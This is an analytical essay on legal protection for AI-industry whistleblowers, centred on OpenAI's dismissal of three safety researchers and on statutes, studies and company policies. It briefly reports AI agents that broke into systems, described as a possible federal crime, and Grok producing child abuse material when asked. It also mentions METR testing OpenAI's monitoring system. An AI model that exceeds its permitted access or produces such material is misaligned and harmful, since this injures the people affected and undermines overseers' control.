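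Each of them also gave a separate account of the dismissal:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working on commitments across several companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
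- **Wang** said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. By her account she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations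 and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Neither account is easy to check. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR. Its statement to NPR seems to suggest some link, since misconduct that "went beyond" work with an evaluator would include some of that work. A company may have good reasons not to publish details from a personnel investigation, but those reasons would do little to explain why OpenAI also gave Korbak no details in private, as he says.

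The researchers' explanation also has a gap. Wang's dismissal, as she describes it, had nothing directly to do with METR, and she accepts that she opened the email. OpenAI may have had a decent case against one of them and a poor one against the others. METR, which could probably say something about Korbak's part in its investigation, declined to comment to NPR.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would cut METR off, but this has not obviously happened. METR published its tests of OpenAI's monitoring system on October 22, three weeks after news of the dismissals. This is weak evidence that METR kept its access, because the three weeks of testing may have begun before the dismissals. Constantin (2026) reported on October 31, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's model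 pause in place until independent oversight existed.

### Whether talking to METR was a protected disclosure

SB 53 would almost certainly not protect an employee's disclosure to METR, whatever the employee said. METR is a private non-profit, and the act protects reports of danger only when they go to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, since they had investigated a serious incident, but that would not make METR an eligible recipient.

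Section 1102.5 has much the same limit. It protects employees even if reporting is part of their job, which would help with Korbak's point that talking to METR was part of his job. But the employee still has to report to a recipient on the list.

The researchers might have more protection for what they had told their managers. Suppose an employee warned her supervisor that OpenAI was giving the public a false account of a catastrophic risk, and then repeated the warning to METR. The warning to her supervisor could be protected, but the one to METR probably would not be. If she showed that warning her supervisor had contributed to her dismissal, the company would need strong proof that it would have fired her just for talking to METR.

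Leopold Aschenbrenner's account shows why the distinction matters. According to Zvi, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it fired him rather than warning him because of his security memo. He had sent the memo to the company's own board, which belongs on a list of internal recipients much more clearly than an outside evaluator does.

An employee could also argue that OpenAI fired her because it expected her to go to the authorities next. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation on that ground, and the subject would have been serious enough, since Senator Blumenthal's office wrote in its September letter that the agents' break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". But she would need some evidence that OpenAI expected her to report, and the company has published none.

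Grassley's bill, if it became law, would leave more room for argument. It covers reports to someone "working for the employer" whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or act. METR's staff worked on OpenAI's premises, at its request, to investigate what its agents had done. Korbak could argue that they were therefore working for the employer, and OpenAI could reply that it had invited them because they were independent. A court might accept either reading. The employee would also have to show that the disclosure concerned a violation of federal law, a security lapse or an inadequate response to a danger.

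The argument would be weaker for Balesni if he was speaking to organisations that OpenAI had not hired as investigators. Accidentally opening an email is not a disclosure, so the bill would not help Wang unless she had made a protected report somewhere else.

Congress or California could remove much of this doubt by adding evaluators to the list of recipients, at least when the company has engaged them and they have agreed to keep its secrets. Employees could then speak to people who understand the evidence, and a company that invited an evaluator in would find it harder to punish staff for answering the evaluator's questions. Present-harm advocates could use the same rule if it covered firms that audit hiring software for bias. Companies would still want to control which documents are shared outside the company, and a law could let them do that by protecting only the disclosure of information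 relevant to the evaluation. The law could not make the evaluator act on a warning, so an employee who heard nothing back would still need someone else to report to.

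## Whether legal protection brings information out

Most of the evidence on what makes people blow the whistle comes from industries other than AI. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) used such evidence to ask how a government office for AI whistleblowers should work. They picked 30 people at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and the website of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, and nearly three-quarters took place in the United States.

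Beri and Baker usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports about the person's job, motives and treatment. When they couldn't establish a fact for everyone, they gave a range.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Grudges played a part in at least a third of the cases and money in 27 percent. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case. They also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered.

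Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of the 30 whistleblowers. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, which happened to 20 to 30 percent. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half. Fifteen first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent eventually reported it outside.

At least 43 percent of them feared retaliation, and at least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report. A ban on retaliation addresses only the first concern.

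These figures can't show how many more people would speak up if the law protected them. Everyone in the sample spoke up and became well known, so the figures include no one who kept quiet for comparison. If a new law doubled the number of engineers who privately told a regulator about a fault, and their companies then fixed it, few of those engineers would appear on a list of notable whistleblowers. The focus on well-known people probably also explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity. The sample is also small, so one person changes a result by more than three percentage points.

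### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales avoided part of this problem by starting with frauds instead of whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), they examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and asked who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

Employees' share is well below the nearly 40 percent that Katyal cited. But her figure mostly covers people cheating their own employers, which companies usually want to hear about. Dyck and his co-authors studied companies accused of cheating others, which is closer to an AI company hiding a failed test.

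They also found signs that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health-care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees have a better chance of a reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap may have other causes too, since a false medical bill may be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise than misleading accounts.

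In 82 percent of the cases in this sample where the employee was named, that person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job after they spoke up.

### Why a good statute can still lose cases

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers fraud at public companies, has much the same rules of proof as SB 53. These rules favour employees, but employees rarely won early cases. For *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 Labor Department decisions from the Act's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that the department's investigators decided and 6.5 percent of those that went on to its judges. Some of the claims were surely weak, and some employees with strong ones settled. But Moberly also found that officials read the Act narrowly and sometimes misapplied it, for example when deciding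 which companies and reports it covered. Congress has since fixed some of these problems, including the exclusion of many subsidiaries, so the early figures may understate an employee's chances today.

Even with clearer rules, a case can take more than a decade. UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, in 2012, after he reported pressure to slant his research. He won a jury verdict in 2017, but an appeals court overturned it because the jury had not considered whether UBS meant to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he did not have to prove intent to retaliate. A year later the appeals court overturned the verdict again because of a different jury instruction, which left him facing a new trial.

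The employer also holds most of the evidence. An employee who evaluates AI models may know that she lost her job three weeks after reporting a failed test, but only her managers know what they said to each other in those three weeks. Her lawyer has to use the courts to obtain their messages, while the company argues that it dismissed her to cut costs.

Winning a legal case may not restore a whistleblower's career. Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla and later won two legal cases. According to AIWI, he received about £10,000 in compensation and still could not find work.

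Whether a whistleblower has a case can depend on where they reported first. The Supreme Court has held that the anti-retaliation rule in the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial law, does not protect people who report inside their company but not to the SEC. SB 53 and Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act avoid that gap by covering some internal reports.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI treats this as a reason for caution about internal channels, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most people report internally first. Three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021 had first reported internally. Still, an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about, so AIWI's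 advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sensible.

### Whether AI staff know and trust their channels

AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a "large share" of the current and former employees and contractors interviewed did not know or understand how their employer handles whistleblowing. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, so this could mean a few dozen people or only a handful.

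The comments it quotes still explain why someone might stay silent despite a ban on retaliation. One person found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned when someone took the company's whistleblowing training.

These problems are hard for a court to fix. An engineer who stops hearing about interesting projects after filing a report may correctly suspect retaliation but have no evidence to show a judge.

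AIWI and Coventry University have also designed an anonymous survey for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers their concerns, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report. The employees who choose to respond may be unusually worried or unusually trusting. The survey is also not open to data labellers who work for outside contractors, so it will provide little evidence about some of the people present-harm advocates most want to protect.

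Information has come out despite distrust of official channels. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published accounts of 22. Six of these involve named people, including Timnit Gebru, Frances Haugen and Daniel Kokotajlo. In the other 16, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

The anonymous insiders disclosed information that both camps could use. More than 30 current and former xAI data workers said the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. People at OpenAI said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. Few American laws would have protected these people for talking to reporters, so they relied on anonymity.

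Employees who leak information anonymously can still be identified. According to one anonymous account, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that compared leaked news stories with internal messages and documents to work out who had access to the information.

The 16 cases show that leaks can happen without legal protection. But a leak leaves the public with a journalist's summary, while an employee who felt safe going to a regulator could hand over the test results and answer questions about them. The cases can't show how often insiders in either camp stay silent, because AIWI chose which ones to publish.

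### Published policies

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. The three-page policy sent reports through the company's lawyers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that the same lawyers would defend OpenAI if a report led to a dispute.

In January 2026 AIWI assessed a 13-page replacement and found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. The new policy gives the compliance team a central role and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it also promises to check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing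 the case.

AIWI still found no appeals process, no published figures on how well the system works and no language that clearly makes the promise against retaliation enforceable in court. American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will, and that right can override a promise in a company policy. If OpenAI broke its policy by punishing an employee, the employee might still need to rely on a statute.

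Anthropic followed with a policy on breaches of its own safety framework. By mid-2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI among nine leading AI companies had published a whistleblower policy, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had responded to the campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

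Companies' unpublished whistleblowing policies can be broader than the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered questions about their policies in late 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The first three said their policies covered credible safety concerns even when nobody had broken a specific policy. This danger standard is broader than SB 53's because it sets no minimum number of victims. xAI said its policy covered only violations of laws and regulations.

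Companies' own answers should be read carefully, though. The institute asked whether their policies protected disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose the most protective answer, but its note mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws or regulations. An employee who read the answer without the note might wrongly think it was safe to talk to a journalist.

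### What the ratings measure

The *AI Safety Index* also grades companies on governance, which includes their structure and how they treat whistleblowers. Seven outside experts gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai failed.

The experts found a gap between companies' policies and their behaviour. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director who had written a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The experts also marked down OpenAI's record, citing the dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister. OpenAI denies that the dismissal was retaliation.

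The Future of Life Institute found no public reports of retaliation by several other companies. This is hard to interpret, because a company might treat critics well or its critics might be too frightened to speak.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) produced a different order in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies, including on whether staff could safely raise concerns. On that measure Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, got 90 percent, Microsoft and xAI 75 percent, and OpenAI 25 percent. OpenAI lost marks because its framework did not promise to protect people from retaliation, although its separate whistleblowing policy did. xAI scored well for written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what companies do.

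The ratings also cover concerns about catastrophic risk more fully than concerns about present harms. The Future of Life Institute's AI-specific criteria cover whether a policy protects people who report breaches of a safety framework, deception of outside evaluators or poor management of AI risks. A company could meet all of them without mentioning discrimination or the treatment of data labellers. Present-harm advocates would need to check other things themselves, such as whether a content moderator at a supplier can use the same hotline as an engineer.

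Figures on results would be more useful than another rating of the rules, but none of the six companies AIWI examined publishes how many reports it receives, what it does about them or how many of the people who made them later leave. A low number of reports would not necessarily be good news. In a study AIWI cites, which covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 public American companies, firms that received more reports tended to face fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. Their staff may have trusted the system enough to report problems early, or well-run firms may attract both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

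### Advice, a specialist office and larger penalties

Beri and Baker propose a specialist government office that would accept anonymous reports, investigate them, reward people whose reports led to penalties and possibly advise anyone unsure whether to speak up. Advice looks like the cheapest improvement. An engineer often doesn't know whether a worrying test result gives her reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken a rule, and she can't easily ask a colleague without revealing what she knows. Margaret Mitchell asked the Senate for much the same kind of help in 2024. AIWI already runs a service that lets insiders anonymously question independent experts without disclosing confidential information.

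An office would also address the doubt that anyone will act, but only if it has enough staff. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics whom Beri and Baker cite say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small to sort through them. An AI office might receive fewer tips, but each one could take longer to assess, because someone would have to work out whether a strange result came from a dangerous model or a badly designed test.

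*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whistleblower programmes as one of six ways for countries to check that others are following rules on large-scale AI. It describes them as relatively simple and ready to use, but of "unclear effectiveness", because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company that needs 300 engineers to hide a training run faces a much bigger risk of exposure than one that needs three. A whistleblower office could make it easier for one of the 300 to speak, but it would help less if only a few executives knew.

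A company's chance of losing a retaliation claim matters as much for deterrence as the size of the penalty. Larger penalties might help, since California's fixed penalty of $10,000 is trivial to companies. But if employees won only 3.6 percent of their claims, as in Moberly's early cases, even a $1 million penalty would cost a company an average of $36,000 per claim, before legal fees and settlements. Raising the chance of a win to 20 percent would raise that average to $200,000 with the same penalty. Clear definitions and access to a lawyer may therefore do more for an employee than a larger penalty.

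### Whether rewards would favour one camp

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker would use a similar system for AI. They cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments had mixed results on whether money weakens people's moral reasons for speaking. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied used a process that could have paid them, so their own data provide little evidence of how well rewards work.

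Rewards could attract false tips as well as true ones. Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter only if they succeed, because companies have less reason to obey the law if they expect to be fined even when they do. Their argument is right about companies' incentives, but the office would still have to pay people to read the false tips.

Rewards paid as a share of a fine pose a bigger problem for an agreement between the two camps, because they pay nothing when there is no fine. An engineer who shows that her company illegally concealed a failed test could earn a reward. A colleague who warns that a lawful, honestly described model could help someone make a pathogen would get nothing, even if the warning saved thousands of lives. Catastrophic-risk advocates fought for a danger standard to protect employees like this colleague, whom rewards tied to fines would exclude.

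The size of fines could widen the gap. At the SEC's rates, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. The median Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, so even the largest reward would replace less than seven months' pay. The Future of Life Institute mentions a much larger sum, a jury finding of $375 million against Meta over harm to children. If a reward scheme had covered that case, a whistleblower would have received between $37.5 million and $112.5 million at the same rates.

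Rewards would not necessarily help all present-harm advocates. In many discrimination cases, the money goes to the people an employer rejected, and there is no fine for a whistleblower to share. A labeller who reports untreated trauma at an outsourcing firm might expose a small workplace-safety violation or no violation at all. Rewards would mainly help people with evidence of large consumer frauds or harm to children, and such disclosures already fit existing law fairly well.

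Rewards also favour reports of harms that have already happened, because they usually arrive only after an investigation and a penalty. A violation that affects more people may bring a larger fine, so an employee who cares about the money could have a reason to wait, but catastrophic-risk advocates most need her to speak before a release.

Legislators could correct some of this by paying a fixed sum when a warning leads a company or regulator to remove a serious danger, whether or not anyone broke the law. The office would then have to judge how serious the danger had been, which is much harder than calculating a percentage of a fine. It would be simpler to help cover what whistleblowers lose. AIWI offers grants for their defence, and Ifeoma Ozoma's planned fund would have paid for medical care. A public fund for legal fees and lost income could help the engineer with the pathogen results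 and the labeller with traumatised colleagues on the same terms, since payment would not depend on a fine.
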